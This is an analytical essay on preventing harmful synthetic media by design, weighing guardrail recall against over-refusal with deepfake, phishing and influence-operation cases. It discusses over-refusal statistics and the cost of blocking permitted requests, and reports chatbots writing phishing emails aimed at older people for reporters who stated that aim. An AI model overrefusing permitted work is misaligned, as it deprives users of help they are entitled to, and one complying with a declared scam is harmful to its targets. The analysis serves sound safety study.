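# Whether harmful synthetic media can be prevented by design without making generative models less useful

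## Synthetic media, and what preventing its harms by design would mean

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that a generative model has produced or altered. A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large number of examples and then makes new material of the same kind on request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of Romantic poetry: a model trained on enough nineteenth-century English verse can recognise and write new poems in that style. Training adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, until its output fits the examples, so nobody needs to program the rules of the style.

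Such models are now everyday consumer products. More than 1 billion people use the chatbot ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and the company's image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The same kinds of model can fake a politician's voice, write scam letters or turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. How far can developers prevent those uses by design, and what do honest users lose when they try?

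### How the models work

A text model produces one word at a time, or more exactly one token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. The maker trains the model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. During post-training, the maker uses examples of good answers or scores from a grader to teach it to answer well, and usually adds limits on answers that the maker considers harmful.

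Most image models work by diffusion. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers add random noise to real pictures until only noise remains, and train a network to reverse the process step by step. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into a new picture. Because the training pictures come with captions, a written request can steer the result. Developers have extended diffusion to sound and video. *EAR* (2025), a paper on removing chosen subjects from image models, notes the rise of autoregressive models, a rival design that generates a picture in sequence, much as a text model generates a sentence.

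Generative models' ability to depict a particular person matters most for what follows. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) point out in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* that a model trained on photographs of many people tends to draw average, indistinct faces, but with enough photographs of one person it can place that person in any setting. Public figures are the most likely to be in a model already, because public datasets contain so many labelled pictures of them. To depict a private person, a user can supply photographs and either edit one directly or fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of data.

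### The harms and the honest uses

A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, or a real event unfolding in a way it did not. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, uses the word somewhat more broadly, so that an invented newsreader also counts. It sorts deepfakes by whether they are meant to demean, defraud or disinform.

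The main kind of demeaning synthetic media is sexual images of people who did not consent to them, and the targets are overwhelmingly women and girls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. Viewers who know an image is fake can still humiliate the person in it. Sexual images of children are a separate category and are illegal in Britain even when a model made them. Some of the people making them are schoolchildren who use a "nudify" app on a photograph of a classmate.

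Fraud works differently, because the victim has to believe the fake is real. Ofcom describes a case in which a finance worker at a multinational firm sent £20 million to criminals after a deepfake video call. Less elaborate scams imitate a relative in trouble or a celebrity recommending an investment. Political deception also depends on belief, but it usually has to convince many people. Hours before Slovaks voted in 2023, a forged recording circulated in which the politician Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss rigging the election.

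Nobody knows how common most of this is. Embarrassed victims do not report fraud, platforms publish no figures specific to deepfakes, and much of the evidence comes from databases of incidents reported in the press. By one often-repeated estimate, 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. That estimate excludes fraud committed by other means, such as a forged phone call to a grandparent, so it is little help in comparing how common sexual abuse and fraud are.

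Legitimate uses of generative models draw on the same abilities as harmful ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing accounted for 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025, and that about two-thirds of writing messages asked the model to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied. A tenth of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching. By OpenAI's count, requests involving images and other media have since reached 7.8% of messages and are growing fastest. Film studios use generative tools in post-production, and satirists use them too. A French film used them to swap players' faces and expose prejudices about women's football. People who have lost their speech to the nerve disease ALS can speak again in a synthetic voice. Synthetic examples of rare harmful content, such as a live-streamed shooting, can also help train moderation software to remove real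 footage.

Some outputs are wrongful no matter who asks for them, while others are harmful or harmless depending on who uses them, whom they are used on, and what the user claims about them.

### What counts as prevention by design

Prevention by design means measures that the maker builds into a model or product before harm occurs. It excludes police work, the removal of posts by social media platforms, and the punishment of offenders. Ofcom divides responses to deepfakes into prevention, embedding, detection and enforcement, and the first two fall mostly to the makers. Embedding, which covers labels and hidden marks, fits the definition less obviously because a mark does not stop anyone from making a fake. But the model's maker has to apply the mark when the content is created, and a mark that viewers see in time may prevent harm that depends on their believing the fake.

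Blocking an image when it is generated takes far less work than finding its copies across the internet, but it has to be done before most of the relevant facts exist. Bariach and colleagues observe that most harms from a generated likeness arise when someone distributes the picture, since the person who made it knows that it is artificial. A developer who intervenes at generation is therefore often judging a harm that has not happened and may never happen. This is less of a problem for intimate images, which, as Ofcom notes, can devastate a victim even when hardly anyone sees them.

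For a given harm and set of rules, the question is what share of the prohibited output the maker's measures can stop, and what those measures take away from people whose requests the rules allow.

Both halves depend on the phrase "a given set of rules", and the choice of rules can hide much of what users lose. OpenAI and the image company Midjourney have at times banned requests for pictures of politicians such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Under such a ban, declining a harmless cartoon of a president doesn't count as an error, even though the cartoonist has lost something. Users can therefore lose more under strict rules with a low error rate than under loose rules with a higher one.

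### Two kinds of error

A guardrail is any measure in a model or product meant to stop prohibited outputs. It can fail by letting a prohibited output through or by blocking a request that the rules allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 requests reach a guardrail and 10 of them break the rules.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited requests | 8 | 2 | 10 |
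| Allowed requests | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All requests | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of prohibited requests that the guardrail catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Over-refusal means blocking allowed requests, and the guardrail does this to 9 out of 90, or 10%. Because allowed requests greatly outnumber prohibited ones, even that rate means that 9 of the 17 people the guardrail turned away had asked for something permitted. At 3 billion pictures a week, a guardrail that wrongly refused one request for every hundred pictures made would block 30 million allowed requests a week.

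A model can reach 100% recall by blocking every request, or eliminate over-refusal by blocking none, so a fair test has to measure both. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models. It contains 4,600 requests that look dangerous but are harmless, such as one for a tutorial on blowing up infrastructure with fireworks inside the video game Minecraft, and 1,785 that are harmful. Two of the products tested refused the Minecraft request, and two drew the picture.

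The researchers' most telling result is that DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, refused 7.5% of harmless requests touching on individual privacy when they reached it through the interface for programmers, and 88% when they reached it through ChatGPT. The image model was the same in both cases, so a refusal rate evidently describes the whole product, including everything built around the model. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately kept requests that another model often refused.

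Companies tend to publish how often their safeguards stop prohibited images, but not how often they block allowed requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for its September 2026 image models, reports a test with prompts written to provoke prohibited images. For the more precise of the two models, 77.0% of the prompts produced a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended with a prohibited image that the user would have seen. If we exclude the prompts that produced harmless images, and assume that every blocked attempt would otherwise have succeeded, the safeguards caught about 95% of prohibited images, rather than the 99% that the last figure might suggest. The card doesn't report how often the same safeguards blocked allowed requests, so an outsider cannot tell how much they reduced the models' usefulness.

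### Three ways to lose usefulness

Over-refusal dominates the research because it is the easiest loss to count, but it is only one of the ways a guardrail can make a product less useful.

The product may also answer the request, but with a worse picture. When Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting risky-looking requests in safer words, refusals fell, but the new wording often lost the original meaning, so the user received a picture of something else. *SafeEditor* (2025), which proposes repairing unsafe pictures after generation, reports that one earlier method, PromptGuard, gave up too much usefulness for safety, while another, SAFREE, kept more of the usefulness but let more unsafe material through. The paper measured usefulness with an automatic score for how well a picture matches its request. The ranking deserves some caution because it comes from the developers of a competing method,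 but this kind of loss is real, and a count of refusals would miss it.

Other safeguards place burdens on the user. A developer can restrict a tool to vetted users, require proof of identity, or log everything the tool produces to recognise it later. These measures need not cause refusals or make images worse, but they can drive away people who have no passport, or journalists who do not want a company to hold a record of their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists privacy among the objections to such logs.

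These losses can't be added together because they have no common unit, and a maker can reduce one by increasing another. Quietly rewriting requests instead of refusing them improves the over-refusal rate but lowers output quality. Restricting a risky feature to verified users means fewer refusals for them but adds a verification step for everyone. Any claim that a safeguard "does not reduce usefulness" therefore needs to specify which kind of usefulness it means.

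### Where the maker can intervene

The points of control run from the first collection of data to the finished file.

| Point of control | What the maker can do there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Leave out harmful material, or change the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject | OpenAI uses automatic classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data |
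| Trained behaviour | Train the model to decline, or to meet only the acceptable part of a request | The safety limits that makers add in a chatbot's post-training |
| Requests and outputs | Run a filter, a separate program that blocks what it judges prohibited | OpenAI checks the request, any uploaded picture, and the finished image before the user sees it |
| The user | Ask who is requesting, for what purpose and with whose consent | Access for vetted users only |
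| The finished media | Attach a record of origin (provenance) or a signal that software can recognise (a watermark) | OpenAI adds C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of origin, and SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark |

The information available to the maker differs from row to row. The maker chooses training data before anyone uses the model, so that choice applies to all users alike. A filter on requests can use the user's words, and a filter on outputs can use the picture itself. People usually attach false claims to a picture after it has left the product. The maker's control also depends on keeping the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, which allows them to remove the filters and skip the checks on users.

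Most large products use several of these points at once, so that a later layer can catch what an earlier one missed. However, wrongful refusals also accumulate. Suppose two guardrails like the one in the invented example each have 80% recall and 10% over-refusal, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they let through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of prohibited requests, so recall rises to 96%. But an allowed request must pass both, and only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% do, so over-refusal rises from 10% to 19%.

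## Why one writing ability serves both honest and deceptive text

A guardrail works only if it can distinguish prohibited requests from allowed ones. Requests for deceptive writing are often indistinguishable from honest ones, because a fraudster and an office worker both want a clear message that persuades its reader to act.

### What a writing assistant does

Writing well for someone else takes several abilities, and each is as useful to a deceiver as to anyone else.

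| Ability | An honest use | A deceptive use |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A nurse who trained abroad writes up notes in a second language | A scammer removes the mistakes that might have warned a victim |
| Tone | A manager makes a second reminder firmer than the first | A fraudster adds urgency so that the victim acts before checking |
| Persona | A novelist writes letters in a character's voice | A propagandist invents a journalist, with a biography and a style |
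| Translation | A small shop answers customers abroad | A covert campaign posts comments in the language of the country it targets |
| Tailoring to a reader | A job applicant adapts a letter to each employer | A scammer mentions a hobby found on the victim's social media page |

Deceivers took up these abilities early. The covert campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) used the company's models to write comments and articles in several languages, make up names and biographies for social media accounts, and translate and proofread text. Scammers also used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). One network ran a "pig butchering" scam, in which the fraudster befriends a victim over weeks before proposing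 a fake investment. It often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them with friendly replies to their posts about golf, which no sensible rule would prohibit.

Fluency is probably the hardest of these abilities to withhold. Clumsy English used to give many scam emails away, but a developer could restore that warning sign only by making its model write badly for everyone, including people working in a second language, who rely on it most. Misuse of persona and tailoring is slightly easier to detect, since a request may name a real person or describe the intended target. But the user can ask for a template and add those details later.

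### The same email twice

Consider an invented email that two different people might send:

> Hi Priya,
>
> The client has moved the deadline for the Northgate proposal to 5 p.m. today. Could you open the attached draft, check the figures on page 4 and send me your changes as soon as you can? Sorry about the short notice.
>
> Tom

In one case, Tom is Priya's colleague and the attachment is a draft proposal. In the other, a fraudster has learned from Priya's public profile that she works on the Northgate account, and sends the email from an address that looks like Tom's. The attachment opens a fake login page that collects her password. The emails are identical, and Tom and the fraudster may well have given the chatbot the same request, to write a short, polite message asking a colleague to check an attached draft by five o'clock.

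The second email is a fraud because of the false sender, the attachment and Priya's mistaken belief about both. The model's input includes none of these, and the fake login page may not exist yet when the model writes the email.

A guardrail based only on the text must treat a fraudster and a colleague alike when they request the same email. If it blocks 30% of the fraudsters, it also blocks 30% of the colleagues, so recall and over-refusal rise together. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 people who request such an email is a fraudster. Refusing every request would turn away 999 honest users to inconvenience one criminal, who could write the three sentences unaided or try another chatbot.

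Priya and her email provider are better placed to catch the fraud. The provider can check the sender's address and scan the attachment, and Priya can phone Tom.

### Phishing emails tested on real people

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. Some people ask chatbots openly for phishing emails, and these requests often succeed. For *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (Reuters, September 2025), reporters asked six chatbots, including Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI, to write phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots also gave advice on running the campaign, such as the best time of day to send the messages. Grok wrote an email but warned against using it in the real world. The email included the line "Click now to act before it's too late!" (reprinted by MediaPost), which a genuine charity could also use in a fundraising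 appeal.

The reporters then worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, to test whether such emails would fool anyone. They generated several dozen with the chatbots and, as a criminal group might, picked the nine that seemed most likely to succeed, which came from five different chatbots. The recipients were 108 unpaid volunteers, whom the team found, according to International Finance, through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. About 11% of them, or roughly 12 people, clicked, and five of the nine emails drew at least one click.

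Because the group was so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers had also agreed to receive several emails, which may have made them more or less careful than usual. The reporters chose the most convincing emails, so the figure reflects chatbot output selected by a person. That is a fair model of how a criminal would work, but the result doesn't show whether emails written by people would have done better or worse.

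A separate experiment supplies that comparison. Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, describes a tool that gathers public information about a person and uses it to write a personalised phishing email. The experiment covered 101 participants and four kinds of email:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---:|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
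| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI, with a person involved | 56% |

If the four groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 25 people. That is too few to separate 54% from 56%, but enough to show that the other three kinds of email clearly beat the control emails. An automated tool did as well as an expert, so AI mostly saves the criminal labour. These rates are not comparable with the 11% from the Reuters test, which used different emails and a different group of people.

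### Two influence operations that used ChatGPT

Political deception usually needs an audience, and writing is a smaller part of the work than in phishing, where an email needs only one click from one reader. The clearest recent evidence is in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one originating in Iran and one in Russia. Both used false fronts, meaning people or organisations that looked independent of the operators behind them.

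The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) names three of them, Ervin B. Hoskins, Sophia Gonzalez and Michael Harrison, and reports that most of the biographies placed the journalists in the United States. The operators wrote their prompts in Persian and used ChatGPT to revise long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026 in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

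Not all of these placements required fooling an editor. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that one of the invented authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors and has since removed their author pages.

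The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, and almost nobody responded to them. OpenAI rates influence campaigns on a six-point scale by how far they spread. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI gave the articles a 4 and the comments a 2. The operators had the same model for both, so prose quality is unlikely to explain the gap. The articles more likely spread further because they appeared in outlets that already had readers.

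The Russian operation made less use of ChatGPT for public material. It worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used the invented name Mia Clark to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers apparently did not know who employed them. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of which contained original research by the researchers.

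The Russians used ChatGPT mainly for office work, such as writing reports to an unidentified superior about how the campaign was going. OpenAI has published no percentage, but says that in most cases it did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content, and NPR reports that fake material made up a minority of the work. The fake material included forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Antoniuk reports that some of the false claims reached so many people that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials.

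The most successful campaign in those reports depended on impersonation. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Peru from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. Some schools reportedly complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers in response. OpenAI rated the operation 5 out of 6, higher than any other it had disrupted.

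The operators' reports are poor evidence that the operators succeeded, since OpenAI found that they had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. The published articles and the politician's response are better evidence because outsiders can check them.

OpenAI says both operations closely resembled those from before generative AI and "used AI to make some of the workflows easier." According to The Jerusalem Post, the company credits AI with improving scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing its product's contribution as modest. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks AI contributed more in the Iranian case. He told NPR that the model gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar Iranian operation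 a few years earlier. He thinks the Russians used AI mainly as a shortcut, which helped get them caught.

People did much of the work that turned this text into deception. They hired staff, used the false email address and got the stories into print. An earlier Russian case had a similar division of labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) concerns a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work, none of which came from OpenAI's models, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The operators used ChatGPT to write the promotional posts that sent people to the site.

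OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so its reports may understate how much AI an operation used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links one group the company had banned to a campaign that its competitor Anthropic later exposed.

ChatGPT could most plausibly have refused the request to forge a leaked document, although a novelist or a teacher might ask for one too. It had much less reason to refuse to edit an opinion article about a war. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing messages ask for changes to the user's own text, so the Iranians were using ChatGPT in the most ordinary way. Progress reports are just as ordinary. Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries* describes an earlier group that had ChatGPT write performance reviews of its own influence campaign. Such reports can expose an operation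 to an investigator who examines the whole account, but it would be unreasonable to ban all progress reports.

### Does safety belong to the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, drew a general conclusion from cases like the urgent email. Their March 2024 essay, AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, argues that nobody can establish whether a model is safe from misuse by examining the model alone. The argument has three premises:

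1. Whether a piece of writing is misuse depends on its context, such as the page that a link opens or the claim that someone attaches to the text.
2. The model lacks that context, because the user decides how much of it to supply.
3. Without the context, the model cannot separate misuse from legitimate use. It can only help with both or refuse both.

Better training therefore cannot fully solve the problem, and most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor point to email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They expect attempts to solve the problem inside the model to miss some misuse and refuse some harmless requests.

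Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns misuse that breaks none of a model's rules, which would remain possible even if the model followed its training perfectly. Cheating on homework is a simple example, since a model has no way to detect whether an essay question is part of someone's coursework. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, are a separate problem that Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix.

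Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. If a model refused every request to write something false, a propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had 50 times the effect of false material. The case of the Social Research Center later supported part of this reasoning, because much of what it published was genuine research and the deception was about who was paying for it.

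Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions only to the first premise. They accept that some material is wrong however it is used, and give sexual images of children as the main example. A model can refuse such a request without knowing the user's plans, and they consider it important that models do refuse. They make a similar exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces.

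The second premise is strong when someone asks for a single email, but weaker when the model does more of the job. The Reuters reporters told the chatbots that they wanted to con older people, which was enough context for a refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine a system that automates a whole attack, from searching social media profiles to taking over the victim's account. A model carrying out every step would process the malicious parts as well as the harmless ones. A careful criminal could make the premise hold again by splitting the work between several accounts or models, but not every user does this.

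Even if all three premises hold, refusing everything of a certain kind may still be the right policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay originally listed sexual images of adults who did not consent as another exception, alongside images of children. A reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented, so it can block the abusive images only by blocking all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and withdrew the exception, but added that many developers reasonably accept this loss, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks the information to identify the harmful requests in both cases, but honest users would lose more if it refused to write emails.

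Because of that concession, the essay and a reply from May 2024 disagree less than their titles suggest. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding product or the setting where people use it, and objects to blanket statements that rule out either. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that training models to refuse was not useless, so the two sides agree about child abuse images and probably about phishing. They still define "a model property" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor require that the model alone contain enough to decide the question of safety, while Cullen requires only that changing the model is sometimes the best available measure.

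Cullen's test better helps a developer choose where to spend effort, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is a better guide to what the result can guarantee. Engineers have an older version of this division. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream safety" for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. They use "upstream safety" for work on general-purpose models, which usually looks at dangers apart from any specific application.

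Moving defences downstream shifts work from developers to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when fakes become realistic, people have to change how they judge what they see. Email providers, editors and people like Priya do the extra checking, while the company earns money from selling the writing model. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of that burden, but they know of no legal tool that would make them do so.

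### Harm in the content and harm in the use

Distinguishing between two kinds of harm makes the disagreement easier to handle. Someone can recognise harm in the content from the output itself, as with sexual images of children. Harm in the use depends on who uses an output, on whom, and with what claim, as with Tom's email. A developer can try to prevent the first kind by examining what the model produces, but even a perfect examination would not be enough to prevent the second.

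A product review might read, "I've had this kettle for three months. It boils quickly and the handle stays cool." The review is honest if its author owns the kettle and fraudulent if the manufacturer paid for it. The harm lies entirely in the use, since every sentence could be true of the kettle and the reader would still be deceived about who was recommending it. A request for fifty such reviews, each in a different voice, looks more suspicious, but a programmer building an online shop might want them to fill a test page, and someone planning fraud can ask for one review at a time.

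Satirical speeches are a less clear case. The harm still comes from how someone uses the speech, but the content affects how easily someone can misuse it. If a comedian asks for a speech in which the president abolishes Mondays, the text will be too absurd for most readers to believe, even if someone posts it without saying that it is a joke. A speech in which the president announces a small, plausible tax increase works as deadpan satire on a comedy programme and as disinformation on a fake news site. A developer could reduce the danger by making every parody obviously ridiculous, but that would spoil satire that depends on being almost believable.

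Some speeches also contain material that is harmful in any setting, such as a real person's home address with a call to attack them, even if the request is called satire. The distinction therefore applies to particular harms, and a single output can contain both harms that depend on the setting and harms that don't.

As with the email, the harm from a cloned voice depends on how it is used, and the words themselves may be harmless. "Grandma, I've had an accident and I need some money" is an ordinary line in a radio play, but the same line could begin a fraud if she heard it over the phone in a copy of her grandson's voice. Someone losing their speech to ALS may want a recording just as realistic, so the quality of an imitation is no guide to its purpose.

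But with the cloned voice, unlike the email, it also matters whether the speaker agreed to the copy. The recording doesn't show this, but the company offering the tool can ask for the speaker's consent before it makes the clone. Consent would not rule out every fraud, because a willing speaker could take part in one, but it would stop a stranger from using the grandson's voice without his knowledge. So even when the harm lies in how the output is used, design can help prevent it if the developer can reasonably obtain the missing fact. For the kettle review, that fact is whether the author bought the kettle, which the shop can check in its customer records but the company that made the writing model cannot.

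## What can and cannot be decided from the request alone

A chatbot often has only the words that someone has typed, and must answer or refuse on that basis.

A simple model shows how much can be decided from the wording of a request. Each user has an honest or malicious purpose that affects what they ask for, but the product sees only the request. In this model, the rules allow the product to help honest users and prohibit it from helping malicious ones, so recall is measured on malicious users' requests and over-refusal on honest users' requests.

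### When to answer

Let q be the probability that a particular request is malicious, b the benefit of answering an honest user, and h the harm of answering a malicious one. The expected benefit of answering is (1 − q) × b, and the expected harm is q × h. The product should answer when the benefit is larger:

(1 − q) × b > q × h

The model should answer unless one malicious user would do more harm than all the honest users who send the same request would gain. The invented figures for Tom's urgent email had 999 honest users for every fraudster. If help saves each honest user 50p worth of time, refusal makes sense only if helping the fraudster adds more than about £500 to victims' expected losses. Help with such a short email probably adds far less. Both b and h count only the difference that the answer makes, which shrinks if the user can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

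Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends similar reasoning. It suggests imagining that 1,000 users sent the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, Claude should probably answer, because most senders are curious or want to avoid an accident. Claude should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could do harm with the answer. By the formula, the harm in such a case would be about a million times as large as the benefit to one honest user. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the harm they could do is slight or the benefit to everyone else is high.

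The rule is hard to apply because there is no common unit for comparing the value of a satirist's cartoon with a victim's humiliation. It also assumes that enough small benefits can outweigh a serious wrong to one person, which many people would reject for some harms. Anthropic doesn't weigh benefits against harms in every case either, since its models must never generate sexual images of children, whatever the supposed benefit.

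The other difficulty is estimating q. Before the product reads a request, its best estimate is the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are malicious. The wording then changes the odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of malicious requests with this wording ÷ share of honest requests with this wording)

In one of Anthropic's examples, the wording of the request is enough to decide. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want to use it to kill their sister. Hardly any honest user would add that detail, so it greatly raises the odds that the request is malicious. Most requests fall between this example and Tom's email. The following figures are invented, and assume that users make only three kinds of request and that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious.

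| Request | Share of honest requests | Share of malicious requests | Honest requests for each malicious one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct the grammar in a letter | 70% | 40% | 1,748 |
| Write an urgent message to a colleague | 29% | 40% | 724 |
| Write a bank's message asking customers to confirm their passwords | 1% | 20% | 50 |

Malicious users are 20 times as likely as honest users to ask for the bank's message. Even so, honest users send 50 of every 51 such requests, perhaps because their firms train staff to recognise phishing. Refusing these requests is right only if the harm from one fraudster exceeds the benefit to 50 honest users. If that harm were 100 times the benefit to one honest user, the product should refuse this request and answer the other two.

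### The most that any guardrail can achieve

The figures in the same table limit how well any guardrail can perform. A guardrail that blocks only the bank's message has 20% recall and 1% over-refusal, a gap of 19 percentage points. Also blocking urgent messages to colleagues raises recall to 60%, over-refusal to 30%, and the gap to 30 points. Blocking everything raises both rates to 100% and reduces the gap to zero. No other combination of blocked messages gives a gap larger than 30 points.

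Mathematicians call this maximum the total variation distance between the two groups' requests. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any one set of requests. The distance is 0 if honest and malicious users send every request equally often, and 1 if they never send the same request. For every guardrail,

recall − over-refusal ≤ total variation distance

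To prove this, let M(x) be the share of malicious requests that have the wording x, H(x) the share of honest requests that have it, and r(x) the probability that the guardrail blocks it. Recall is the sum of r(x) × M(x) over all possible requests, and over-refusal is the sum of r(x) × H(x), so the gap between them is the sum of r(x) × [M(x) − H(x)]. Since r(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the guardrail blocks every request for which M(x) is greater than H(x) and answers all the others. That maximum is the total variation distance between M and H.

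If the two groups send the same requests in the same proportions, as with Tom's email, M(x) equals H(x) for every x, so every term is zero and the guardrail is no more accurate than a coin toss.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies this inequality to software that detects AI-written essays. In one worked example, a university requires that no honest student face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation. If the student whose writing most resembles AI output is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the software can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. Better engineering cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the overlap between that student's writing and AI output.

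Garland also shows that an average over-refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some people, because each subgroup of honest users has its own distance from the malicious group. Suppose the distance between phishing trainers' requests and fraudsters' requests is only 0.05. A guardrail that blocks 80% of the fraudsters' requests must then block at least 75% of the trainers' requests, even if it rarely blocks other honest users.

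Looking inside the model does not get around this limit. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, come from the text it receives and contain no further facts about the sender, so no detector can use them to separate two requests with the same wording. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports tests of detectors that read these activations. With thresholds set on other data, the main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Some alternatives blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. The limit does not explain these failures, because the harmless requests were worded differently from the harmful ones and a better detector might separate them.

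Several requests from one person can reveal more than a single request. Garland cites earlier work showing that reliable detection takes roughly 1 divided by the square of the distance in independent samples. Ignoring a constant that depends on the required accuracy, that is 4 samples at a distance of 0.5 and 400 at 0.05. Using a record of each user's requests goes beyond deciding from the request alone, and the record helps little if a fraudster opens a new account for each email.

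### Why rare misuse leads to many wrongful refusals

A guardrail with high recall and a low over-refusal rate can still block far more allowed requests than harmful ones. Suppose a product receives 3 billion requests a week, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its guardrail has 96% recall and 1% over-refusal. The guardrail catches 2.88 million of the 3 million harmful requests and misses 120,000. It also blocks about 30 million of the 2.997 billion allowed requests.

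The guardrail in this example is very good, with a gap of 95 points. The total variation distance between harmful and allowed requests must therefore be at least 0.95, so the two hardly overlap. That might be true of requests for sexual images of children, but not of requests for urgent emails.

If only the base rate changes, the results for the same guardrail are:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Allowed requests blocked | Harmful share of everything blocked |
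|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 288 million | 12 million | 27 million | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 28.8 million | 1.2 million | 29.7 million | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.88 million | 120,000 | 30 million | 8.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 288,000 | 12,000 | 30 million | 0.95% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 57,600 | 2,400 | 30 million | 0.19% |

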